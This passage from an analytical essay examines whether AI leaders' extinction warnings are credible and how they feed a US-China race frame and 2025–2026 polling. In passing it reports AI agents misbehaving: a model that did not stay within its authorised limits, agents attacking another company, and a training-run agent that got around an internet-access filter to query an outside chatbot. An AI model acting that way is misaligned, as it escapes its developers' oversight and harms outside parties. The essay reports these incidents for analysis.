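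Suppose there are 100 sincere leaders and 100 self-serving ones, and that 30 of the sincere leaders but only 5 of the self-serving ones give up something valuable for the sake of safety. Then 30 of the 35 leaders who make the sacrifice, or about 86%, are sincere. This calculation applies Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability when new evidence arrives.

| What the leader does (invented figures) | Sincere leaders who would do it | Self-serving leaders who would do it | Belief in sincerity, starting from 50% |
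|---|---|---|---|
| Issues a warning | 80% | 60% | 57% |
| Makes a costly sacrifice | 30% | 5% | 86% |
| Could make the sacrifice but does not | 70% | 95% | 42% |
| Withdraws a faulty product after a scandal | 60% | 45% | 57% |

In this example, not making a sacrifice counts only mildly against a leader, because most sincere leaders don't make one either. The listener's initial belief also matters. A listener who starts out giving the leader only a 10% chance of being sincere goes up to 13% after a warning and 40% after a sacrifice. More warnings from the same leader won't raise that estimate much, since a leader who finds one warning useful will probably issue another.

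The example also simplifies by treating every leader as either sincere or self-serving, when many are probably both. People who start AI companies tend to expect AI to become extremely powerful, so even the sincere ones may overestimate its dangers as well as its benefits.

### The pauses and delays of 2026

The last row of the table resembles OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra. According to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026), the company dropped a public release planned for October because the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do. Giving up a release is expensive, but customers don't want a model that exceeds its instructions, and OpenAI's agents had already attacked another company that summer. A company that cared only about lawsuits and its reputation might well have made the same decision. With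 the invented figures in the table, the decision is no better evidence of OpenAI's sincerity than a warning would be.

Similar doubts apply to OpenAI's pauses in training. Axios reported that the company paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in August. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) reports that it announced a broader pause in September, after an agent in a training run got around a filter on internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI lost time in a fast-moving business, which is evidence of real concern, but both pauses followed security failures that any company would need to fix, whatever its leader thought about extinction.

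In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and that it had often given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* quotes him as saying that no safety or security incident was behind the decision. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others. Smaller research projects continued.

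Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, so nobody can confirm that it changed. But the post also mentions that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus, as a risk to investors. A false statement there can have legal consequences, so the delay was probably real. It is less clear whether the delay hurt Anthropic, since the company kept releasing new models throughout the autumn.

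Anthropic's share price doesn't show whether investors punished the company for the warning. It rose by about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei published the second essay, but according to Tech Trenches, an index provider was adding the company to its global indexes that day, which forces some funds to buy. Although the essay called for slower AI, investors also found evidence in it that Claude worked. Mynavi News reported that shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell after readers noticed a passage on how Claude was helping Anthropic replace outside software with its own.

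Amodei also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. He recommended that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The mathematician Häggström, who wants development to stop altogether, compares the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon (*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, 2026). A self-serving company could easily make a sacrifice this small too, so it is weaker evidence than the 86% in the example.

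A company's private requests to legislators are also evidence. Tech Trenches describes a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress, which became public in October. The bill would have let a court halt a model only if the Commerce Department requested it and there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. It would also have overridden some state rules, though Amodei's November essay opposes overriding them in most areas. After the bill became public, an Anthropic employee said the company would revise the provision on state rules.

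thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, judges that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a cost to itself and sometimes doesn't. He praises the promise to admit outside evaluators, but reports that the companies have not given them the full access of an employee, partly to protect trade secrets. That access matters for judging the other promises. An evaluator who could see which projects used a new model during its first 14 days could confirm that Anthropic had kept its word, whereas at present the public has to take the company's word for it.

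## How warnings about powerful AI can support the case for building it first

Two listeners who are equally convinced by Amodei's warning that a group of AI agents could soon take over the internet may draw different conclusions, one that companies should slow down and the other that the United States should have such agents before China does. The second listener has adopted the race frame, which presents AI as a contest in which the first to build the strongest system gains decisive power.

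People who want to stop advanced AI and people who want to build it first often agree that it would confer great power, but they disagree about who would hold that power. Who builds the AI matters a great deal if it obeys its makers, because they would then hold the power, but it hardly matters if nobody can control the AI. A warning that stresses only how powerful AI will become therefore helps both sides.

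In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the assumptions used to justify a race to superintelligence also count against it. They say the United States has a reason to race only if superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and states care above all about survival. But under those assumptions, a state that expects permanent defeat also has a reason to attack before its rival finishes. They conclude that a race would raise the risks of war between great powers, of losing control of the AI, and of damage to liberal democracy. Anyone who accepts the assumptions should therefore worry about racing, but the argument doesn't show what a government should do if its rival races anyway.

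### Warnings and the founding of three laboratories

People who feared advanced AI helped start DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, wrote his doctoral thesis on superintelligent machines and said in 2011 that AI was his number one risk for the century. In 2010 he and Demis Hassabis met the investor Peter Thiel through a conference organised by MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute. Journalists credit Yudkowsky with introducing them. Thiel's fund became an early backer of DeepMind.

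The evidence is better for OpenAI, because its founders' emails became public in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. In February 2015 Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In May he emailed Musk that its development almost certainly couldn't be stopped, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first, and he suggested a Manhattan Project for AI. In 2017 Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, two other founders, wrote that OpenAI existed partly to prevent a dictatorship based on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. They mentioned Musk's fear that Hassabis might create one. OpenAI's founders thus framed AI development as a race from the start, but the rival they feared was another company.

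Anthropic repeated the pattern with OpenAI as the rival. Its founders left OpenAI because they were alarmed by OpenAI's pace, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, led Anthropic's first funding round of $124 million in 2021. The company publicly argued that if powerful AI is coming regardless, developers who care about safety should be at the frontier.

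These records show that warnings influenced the founders' motives and some of their investors, but not that AI would have developed more slowly without the warnings. In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had probably done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI, by getting many people interested in it, helping DeepMind get funding and contributing to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman took part in that decision, so his account is some evidence. But he was also teasing one of his harshest critics, and added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve a Nobel Peace Prize for it.

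In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (Palladium, January 2025), Ben Landau-Taylor argues that people who feared superintelligence spread the belief that it was achievable and supremely powerful, and so inspired the laboratories they now say will destroy us. He thinks they then took the same message to Western governments, where it will probably have the same result.

The usual reply is that powerful AI would have been developed even without the warnings, and this seems likely. Google began a deep learning project in 2011 without prompting from Yudkowsky. Geoffrey Hinton's group in Toronto made its breakthrough in image recognition in 2012, and Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, in 2017. Sales to video game players had funded much of the development of the necessary chips.

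The reply is weaker on timing. OpenAI bet on very large language models earlier and more heavily than its competitors, and its release of ChatGPT pushed Google to move faster. Without OpenAI, the world might have reached the same point some years later, though nobody can say how many.

Defenders add that the warnings led to companies whose founders fear their own product, and that such companies are more likely to pay for research on controlling it. But this research can also speed up the product's development. In 2017, safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed how to train a system on people's judgements of its behaviour, and OpenAI later used this method to turn a language model into ChatGPT.

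### How the race frame reached Washington

Fear of losing an AI race to China is older than most public talk of extinction. Transformer dates it to 2017, when China's government announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030. That year, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later decided this was a sales pitch. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, searched more than seven million newspaper articles from 2012 to 2020 for four ways of presenting AI, and found that competition between countries was more common than killer robots, an economic gold rush or a world without work.

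Companies soon used the frame against regulation in disputes that were not about superintelligence. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restricting facial recognition would leave Americans behind Chinese competitors. The AI Now Institute, which criticises the industry's power, finds that companies made the same argument against a federal data protection law and antitrust reform.

People worried about superintelligence had more influence under President Biden. His administration restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022. Transformer reports that it did so partly because some officials believed the first country with AGI would gain irreversible dominance. Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford, was among the people behind the controls. Transformer also names CSET and RAND, a research institute, as influences, and discloses that its main funder,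 Coefficient Giving, paid for work at both. This part of its account is more believable because a publication has little to gain from criticising its funder's role.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's long essay "Situational Awareness", published in June 2024, is the best-known example of this framing. He had worked at OpenAI on controlling superhuman AI, and he takes the danger of losing control seriously. He argues that AGI could arrive by 2027 and superintelligence soon after, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that the free world's survival depends on staying ahead of the Chinese Communist Party. He treats the danger as a reason to go faster, because a country with a long lead can use some of that time to work on safety, which it could not do in a close race.

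*Against racing to AGI* (2025) recounts that a commission that advises Congress on China recommended, in its 2024 report, a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The recommendation came months after the essay and resembles it, but that doesn't prove the essay caused it. Ivanka Trump's praise for the essay on social media that September is better evidence of its reach. Aschenbrenner also started an investment fund that, according to Transformer, now manages over $1.5 billion, mostly invested in energy, chips and data centres.

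The language of 2025 was blunter. Vice President Vance told a Paris summit in February that the AI future would be won by building, not by worrying about safety. Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", a remark that *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes as typical of how policymakers use the rivalry to argue for light rules at home. In July, the administration put "Winning the Race" in the title of its AI Action Plan and wrote in the first line that the United States was in a race for global dominance in AI.

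However, Landau-Taylor's thesis explains this policy less well than it explains the chip controls. Sriram Krishnan, the White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". His colleague David Sacks defined victory as a world that runs on American technology instead of Chinese. Someone can want to win that race for market share without believing that AI could threaten anyone's survival. The administration would probably have pursued market share even if nobody had warned about superintelligence.

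### What race talk does, even without a race

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, distinguish the risks of an actual race from the risks of talking about one. A race gives developers a reason to cut corners on safety and may lead to conflict. Talk of a race can have similar effects before any race exists, because a developer who thinks a competitor is close has the same reason to hurry even if that belief is wrong. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted researchers to find other ways to describe the rush to build AI that would encourage collaboration.

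In later work, Ó hÉigeartaigh has called the story of a race to superintelligence a dangerous fiction. He concludes that it is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). Transformer's article, whose author wrote a longer paper with him, lists the evidence. China's main AI plan focuses on using the technology across the economy and mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that the country will explore paths to general AI. The Chinese government also has not gathered computing power in one place, as a serious national effort would require.

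"Fiction" is probably too strong. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. In September 2025 Alibaba's Eddie Wu set out a route to superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion of investment. Governments also hide military programmes. The evidence shows that China's public priorities differ from those American politicians describe, but not what China would do if it believed those politicians.

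China may come to believe American talk of a race. Samm Sacks, a researcher on China, was at a conference in Shanghai when the AI Action Plan appeared. One Chinese participant there said that the plan's first line made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. Talk of a race can weaken the people in China who might support an agreement.

### A threat to the nation or to humanity

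Securitisation theory, from international relations, offers a way to tell these messages apart. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set it out in a 1998 book. They argue that an issue becomes a matter of security when someone with authority presents it as a threat to something's survival, and an audience accepts that the threat justifies exceptional measures. They call the threatened thing the referent object. It might be a state, a language or a species.

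Someone who warns that uncontrolled AI could kill everyone makes humanity the referent object, meaning the thing to be protected, and the natural remedy is a joint one, such as a treaty. If the warning is instead that China could get superintelligence first, the referent object is the nation, and the natural remedy is a larger and more secret national programme. Both speakers talk about survival and ask for emergency action. An official who hears both may remember only that AI is a matter of survival, and turn to the institutions that already handle such matters, the armed forces and intelligence agencies.

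The political scientist Nathan Sears argued that great powers often fail to treat dangers to humanity as shared because rivalry leads them to think first of threats to themselves. The early atomic age fits this explanation well. Scientists had warned of an arms race that could destroy civilisation, and in June 1946 the United States proposed an international authority to control atomic energy. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to give up their bombs first. The talks failed by the end of the year, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Leaders on both sides had understood how terrible the weapon was, which made each less willing to be without it.

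If the warnings about loss of control are right, superintelligence would endanger its owner from the moment it was built, whereas an atomic bomb in a guarded store is mainly dangerous to other people. This difference helps those who warn about AI, but listeners will recognise the danger to the owner only if the warning states it clearly.

### An illustration of when restraint pays

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on this point. Suppose our country can build superintelligence first or hold back. If it holds back, a rival builds it unless a deal between the two countries holds. A disaster scores −100, and the rival building superintelligence safely scores −50. Our country building it safely scores 0, as does a deal that holds.

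If disaster follows 10% of the time when we build first and 20% of the time when the rival does, building first has an expected loss of 10 points. Holding back without a deal has an expected loss of 60 points, with 20 from the risk of disaster and 40 from the 80% chance of losing the race without a disaster. Restraint is better only if the chance that the deal fails, multiplied by 60, is below 10, so the deal must have more than about an 83% chance of holding.

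If *a* is the chance of disaster if we build and *b* is the chance if the rival builds, the required chance of a deal is 1 − *a* ÷ (*b* + (1 − *b*) ÷ 2). The table shows the required chance for other beliefs about the danger.

| Chance of disaster if we build | Chance of disaster if the rival builds | Necessary chance that a deal holds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 82% |
| 10% | 20% | 83% |
| 10% | 90% | 89% |
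| 50% | 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 90% | 5% |

Suppose a campaigner convinces people that the rival's AI would be a disaster 90% of the time, but leaves them thinking that ours would be fairly safe. The warning has frightened them badly, but it has also made restraint harder to justify. If the campaigner then convinces them that our own AI is just as dangerous, the chance of a deal needed to justify restraint falls from 89% to 5%. More alarm helps the case for restraint only when it concerns what happens if we build, so where people think the danger lies matters more than how alarmed they are.

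Aschenbrenner's essay also suggests, by talking of the free world's survival, that losing to the rival would be as bad as disaster. If so, the 83% rises to 90% and the 5% to 10%. Fear of defeat makes restraint harder to defend in every row of the table, although people who expect disaster from any superintelligence would still accept a fairly doubtful deal.

The calculation treats the chance of a deal as fixed, but that chance depends on what the rival believes. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models both sides. Two states each choose either to race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or to pause. If both consider catastrophe minor compared with losing, both race. If both consider it bad enough, each would rather pause even if the other doesn't. Between these extremes, the states may prefer a joint pause but fear that the other will cheat, or the leader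 may pause while the state behind takes the opportunity to race.

The preprint concludes that a pause can be in a state's own interest, contrary to the common view. Two of the seven researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which wants such a pause. The preprint's model assumes that a catastrophe ruins both states, whoever causes it. Someone who thinks that only the other side's AI would go wrong doesn't accept that assumption, so a campaigner has to establish it before the conclusion follows for them.

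### What experiments and polls find about China

The best experiment on these frames is a June 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which registered its analysis in advance (GovAI, 2019). Everyone first read that an AI arms race with China was beginning. Some then read one of three short news articles, assigned at random. In the first, a security official said that America should invest heavily to stay ahead. In the second, Elon Musk warned that the arms race could lead to a catastrophic war. The third gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

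GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports that the appeal to stay ahead and Hawking's appeal to common humanity both had little effect. Only the article with Musk's warning made a difference, lowering agreement that the country should invest more in military AI by 27%. It did not significantly raise support for cooperating with China.

This result fits poorly with securitisation theory, because the article that put humanity first did worse than one that mainly described a dangerous race. But the two articles quoted different men, so the messenger may explain the difference. The nationalist article's failure also doesn't prove that nationalist messages are weak, because all participants, including the control group, had just read about an arms race, which left the article little to add.

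People felt little need to choose between investing in military AI and cooperation. Agreement with one was almost unrelated to agreement with the other (correlation −0.05). People who read Musk's warning were more likely to see the two as alternatives. GovAI concludes that a warning about the race needs to explain the trade-off, because readers don't work it out for themselves.

A newer experiment, Cheng (2026), found that messages presenting foreign technology as a threat to the nation significantly lowered people's warmth towards a foreign AI system. Neither study included questions about domestic regulation, and no published experiment appears to have tested directly whether mentioning China lowers support for such regulation.

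Swartz, in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, describes an April 2026 Change Research survey of 2,702 registered voters. When they had to choose, a majority preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead in AI to China. More Republicans supported regulation than opposed it, even with that risk. Change Research published no percentages for this question. In its March 2025 survey, most voters also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China down, so voters hold both aims and put safety first only when forced to choose.

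Americans also care less about leading in AI than political speeches suggest. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (June 2026) found that 43% of Americans thought it extremely or very important for their country to lead the world in AI. The share was 54% among Republicans and 34% among Democrats, and people over 65 were more than twice as likely to say so as people under 30. Three times as many people thought China was ahead as thought the United States was.

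Most people who believe they are already losing the race do not oppose rules, which suggests that the race frame has not persuaded the public that rules are a luxury. The frame's main audience seems to be in Washington. Samm Sacks told Transformer it is an "open secret" there that attaching the word "China" to anything gets it done.

### How a warning gives opponents something to attack

Warnings can also help their opponents by giving them an enemy. Opponents call people who expect a catastrophe "doomers", which makes a claim about machines sound like a personality flaw. The investor Marc Andreessen also applied the language of catastrophe to a different danger in an essay against AI regulation, where he said that the greatest risk of AI was that China would gain global dominance.

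In California, for example, groups worried about catastrophic risk supported SB 1047, which gave the bill's opponents a specific text and specific people to campaign against. Andreessen's firm paid for a website telling Californians that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The Meta-funded American Edge Project ran advertisements about the race in 2025, and its head argued that a patchwork of state laws would help China surge ahead.

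The money has grown since. In August 2025 Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Andreessen's firm launched Leading the Future, a political committee that raised over $100 million. It supports candidates who share its agenda and opposes policies that it says would help China gain superiority in AI. Meta started two committees of its own. The model for this approach was Fairshake, a cryptocurrency committee that Chris Lehane, now OpenAI's head of global affairs, had helped to design. Fairshake's advertisements rarely mentioned cryptocurrency. They attacked or praised politicians on other grounds, and legislators learned that opposing the industry could hurt their chances of election. A committee like this can influence legislators without making voters dislike "doomers" or worry about China.

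The race frame can also make an advocate of cooperation look like a dupe. In spring 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders appeared at the Capitol with two Chinese scientists to ask for international rules on AI. Conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials, and the head of the American Edge Project said lawmakers like him were walking into a propaganda campaign against American data centres. A call for a treaty is easier to attack this way than a call for a safety test, because a treaty requires talking to China.

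It is less clear that the warnings caused the opposition. Companies fought data protection and antitrust bills with the same argument and would have fought any costly AI law, including one about jobs or children. Warnings about extinction probably affected how opponents described themselves more than whether they opposed regulation. The warnings may also have increased the opposition, since a demand to stop development threatens a company's whole business rather than the small part affected by a rule on chatbots for children.

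### The summer and autumn of 2026

Events in 2026 suggest that belief in AI's power does not reliably lead to racing, even among the people who build it. In July employees of AI companies published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier", and in September Amodei used the phrase for his essay. In 2024 he had favoured what he called an "entente", in which democracies would scale up AI quickly, keep advanced chips from their rivals, and use the resulting lead to bargain with authoritarian states. By September 2026 he wanted slower progress and an agreement with those same states.

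His estimate of AI's power had not fallen in between. One of his two reasons for slowing down was the attack on Hugging Face, which placed the danger inside the leading country's own laboratories. In the illustration, restraint is worthwhile only to someone who believes the danger lies there. This is one man's account of his own motives, and he has other reasons to want slower progress in his industry. But it suggests that an incident at home can persuade someone to support slowing down when a more frightening forecast cannot.

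Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026) reports that, before meeting Xi Jinping in September, President Trump opposed new rules that might slow AI but said the authorities could step in if necessary. After the meeting, he said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". By then he was calling the technology "super intelligence", using as praise a term that Nick Bostrom's book made famous as the name of a danger.

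Yet the same meeting produced an agreement with China. On 25 September the White House announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "Super Intelligence" and a channel for reporting incidents. The Chinese statement used nearly the same sentences, with "AI" in place of the new name (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said beforehand that the two sides were discussing agents that get out of control and cyberattacks by non-state groups. Neither country can blame the other for these dangers, which may be why they could agree to talk about them.

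Bessent's statements show that framing AI as a race is compatible with recognizing a shared danger. In spring he wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting another country set the global standard. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, he said in November that work on the dialogue had begun and that he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Similarly, Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 and kept building missiles for another two decades. An emergency channel may even make leaders more comfortable with a race.

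The agreement therefore counts against the strongest form of Landau-Taylor's thesis, that persuading governments AI is powerful only makes them want it, but it doesn't show that governments will hold back. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the summit's modest results might already be close to the most that US-China relations allow. He added that China is near enough to the lead to think it can catch up.

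The race frame makes even the incident channel harder to set up. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to require its own major companies to report serious incidents, and that the two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be to qualify. Opponents of an American reporting law could use the existing argument that new rules for American companies help China.

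## High concern and limited action in 2025 and 2026

Experiments on warnings about AI usually last a few minutes and reach a few thousand paid participants. In September 2026 far more people saw such warnings in the news, and more than two-thirds of Americans in that month's Reuters/Ipsos survey said they had followed news of AI companies' calls for a slowdown. Most people told pollsters they were worried, but few ranked AI among their most important issues. The most widespread organised opposition was to data centres, and it had little to do with fear of extinction.

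### From Jacob Coxon's resignation to a bill in Congress

Coxon had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. When he resigned on 8 September, he wrote on X that the companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI pursue the goals its makers intend), publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone. He put the chance at more than 10% within a decade and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligent systems.

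SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), an October blog post, describes what happened next. Coxon told the BBC that people building the technology were "genuinely frightened" and that some colleagues had looked at rural property. Amodei published his essay on 12 September. President Trump said he was not concerned about extinction, only about failing to win at AI, and later called the fears a hoax.

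Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a law to ban superintelligence and pause frontier development, with penalties modelled on those for illegal nuclear weapons work. They announced the proposal on 3 September, before Coxon resigned, so his warning can't have prompted it. The warning may have won them more attention when they unveiled the bill on 23 September. Between those dates, Sanders and Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, headlined a Washington forum, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*.

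SmarterArticles concludes that "nothing happened" among the public. Its most exact measure is a march of about 300 people through London on 28 February, more than six months before Coxon resigned. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that a San Francisco protest in March drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. These turnouts show that the movement was tiny before September, but they don't measure how people reacted to Coxon. The SmarterArticles post also appeared only five weeks after he resigned, which is very little time for a movement to form.

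### What people answer when pollsters mention extinction

In October 2025, 53% of the 1,770 adults polled by Yahoo/YouGov (2025) thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports a poll of 2,064 adults, commissioned by Politico and conducted from 13 to 15 September 2026. In that poll, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, a total of 63%.

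SmarterArticles treats the September figure as evidence that the warnings raised belief, but the two questions are too different to support that conclusion. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% could reasonably call it a moderate risk but would not call it somewhat likely.

Other question wordings produce figures from about a quarter to nearly three-quarters. Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* (2025) reports that 69% were at least somewhat concerned about that possibility, and Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival. But The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) found that 27% of registered voters thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct. Chapman University's annual survey of American fears covers more immediate harms, and Marketplace's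 *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* reports that two of these entered the top ten for the first time in 2026.

The table also includes two older YouGov polls, one from April 2023 and one from November 2023 (YouGov 2023). Words in quotation marks are the pollsters' own.

| When | Who asked | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | YouGov | How concerned people are that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
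| November 2023 | YouGov | The same | 43% very or somewhat concerned |
| July–August 2025 | Verasight | How concerned people are about "AI dominating humans" | 69% at least somewhat concerned |
| October 2025 | Yahoo/YouGov | How likely it is that "AI will destroy humanity" at some point | 53% very or somewhat likely |
| Spring 2026 | Chapman, reported by Marketplace | How afraid people are of many different things | AI "harming the political process" third, AI "hurting the economy" seventh |
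| May–June 2026 | The Argument | How likely AI is to make humanity extinct | 27% likely |
| 13–15 September 2026 | Politico, reported by The Blaze | How great the risk is that AI will destroy humanity | 63% at least moderate |
| September 2026 | Quinnipiac University | How concerned people are that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

Questions about concern tend to produce high figures, partly because they are ambiguous. A participant in *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that people may answer YouGov's question by saying either how worried they are, given how unlikely they think extinction is, or how bad extinction would be. Nearly everyone should be very concerned in the second sense.

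A different problem with the Yahoo/YouGov question is that everyone counted in the results chose either likely or unlikely. In the same list of predictions, 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, while 63% thought it likely that AI would become too intellectually advanced for humans to control. Since the two figures add up to 124%, at least 24% must have thought both were likely. The two predictions are hard to reconcile, though not strictly contradictory, and many people had probably not thought about either before.

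People can also report high concern about AI without sharing Coxon's fears. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting by themselves.

### How much of the worry was new

Polls that repeat a question word for word measure change better. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. In the September survey it was 53%. The increase came well before Coxon resigned, and the warnings didn't visibly add to it. But the question is about daily life, so it could have missed a rise in fear of extinction.

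YouGov (2025) found more concern about extinction than in March of that year, while fewer people expected AI to cut jobs in their own industry. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, from September 2026, reports that since 2023 concern had risen from 42% to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%.

Politico's poll found a smaller political gap on whether AI is dangerous than on whether to pause its development. Landymore (2026) reports in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* that 70% of Kamala Harris's voters and 60% of Trump's saw at least a moderate risk. A pause had the support of 58% of Harris voters and 44% of Trump voters, while 40% of Trump voters wanted development to continue, as Trump did.

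Support for a pause also depends on which alternatives a poll offers. In Politico's poll, 48% favoured a pause overall and 31% favoured carrying on. When Quinnipiac also offered the option of slowing down, 47% chose it and only 30% wanted companies to stop until someone could evaluate the systems' safety.

Landymore reports that only 26% thought AI leaders' warnings were a marketing stunt, although 74% of those Quinnipiac surveyed had little or no trust in those leaders. People can distrust a chief executive and still believe his warning, perhaps because it confirms what they already suspected about his company.

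### Where AI ranks among other problems

The Argument's poll of 3,008 registered voters is the most useful for comparing belief with salience because it measured both in the same people. It found that 27% thought extinction likely and 6% put AI among their two most important issues, but only 2% did both.

In the same figures, thinking extinction likely seems to have little effect on how highly voters rank AI. About 7% of those who thought it likely put AI in their top two (2 out of 27), compared with about 5% of everyone else (4 out of 73). Rounding makes both percentages rough, but on these figures most of the voters who put AI in their top two did not expect it to end humanity. They presumably had other reasons, such as jobs, children or data centres.

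Other rankings are less informative about concern over AI than they look, because people couldn't choose an item that wasn't on the list. SmarterArticles notes that AI was not among the 16 national worries in Gallup's March 2026 survey, where health care ranked first, with 61% worried a great deal about it. AI was also missing from the 13 national problems whose history appears in Pew Research Center's *Appendix* (2026), where the role of money in politics ranked first at 74%.

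An open question avoids this problem by letting people name any issue. Gallup asked such a question in 107 countries between March and October 2025. AP's *Americans are exceptionally anxious about their political system, new Gallup polling shows* (2026) reports that about a third of Americans named politics and government, and about a third of younger Americans named the economy and affordability. But open questions can understate concern about AI, since someone who fears that AI will take their job may answer "the economy".

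Polls may well record some worry about AI as worry about unemployment. The share of Americans who called unemployment a very big problem rose from 25% in February 2025 to 36% in April 2026. Saad (2026) reports in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* that 27% of workers feared technology could make their job obsolete, seven points more than a year earlier. McClain and Park (2026) also link young adults' growing concern about AI to job losses in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*. AI's low rankings may therefore understate how much its economic effects matter to people. They are unlikely to understate fear of extinction, because no other issue on the usual lists would include it.

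The Chapman survey measures how afraid Americans are of each thing, not which problem they put first. Its results therefore do not necessarily contradict the findings above, even though AI's effect on politics ranked third among all fears, ahead of climate change. September's warnings did not affect the result, because Chapman collected its data in the spring.

### The midterm elections

The elections of 3 November gave voters a chance to act on their worries with almost no effort. Five days earlier, Saad (2026) reported in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* that voters' top priorities were the economy, health care and the war with Iran.

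Voters who did want to vote against AI had no obvious party to choose, and even an unpopular issue can decide few races if both candidates sound alike on it. In an April Fox News poll, 51% thought the Democrats would handle AI better and 46% the Republicans, which is within the margin of error (Fox News' *Meta's $600B AI investment could reshape jobs and America's workforce* (2026)). An NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters, described by The Washington Times (2026), found that only 26% viewed AI favourably and that voters did not trust either party to deal with it adequately.

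Election results are poor evidence of what voters thought about AI. The industry's political committees could campaign on other subjects, as Fairshake did, so a victory for a candidate they backed doesn't show that voters agreed with them about regulation. A better test would compare a district where a candidate campaigned on AI with a neighbouring district where none did. Local contests over a planned data centre would be better still, because voters there know what they are choosing.

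### Five explanations for the gap

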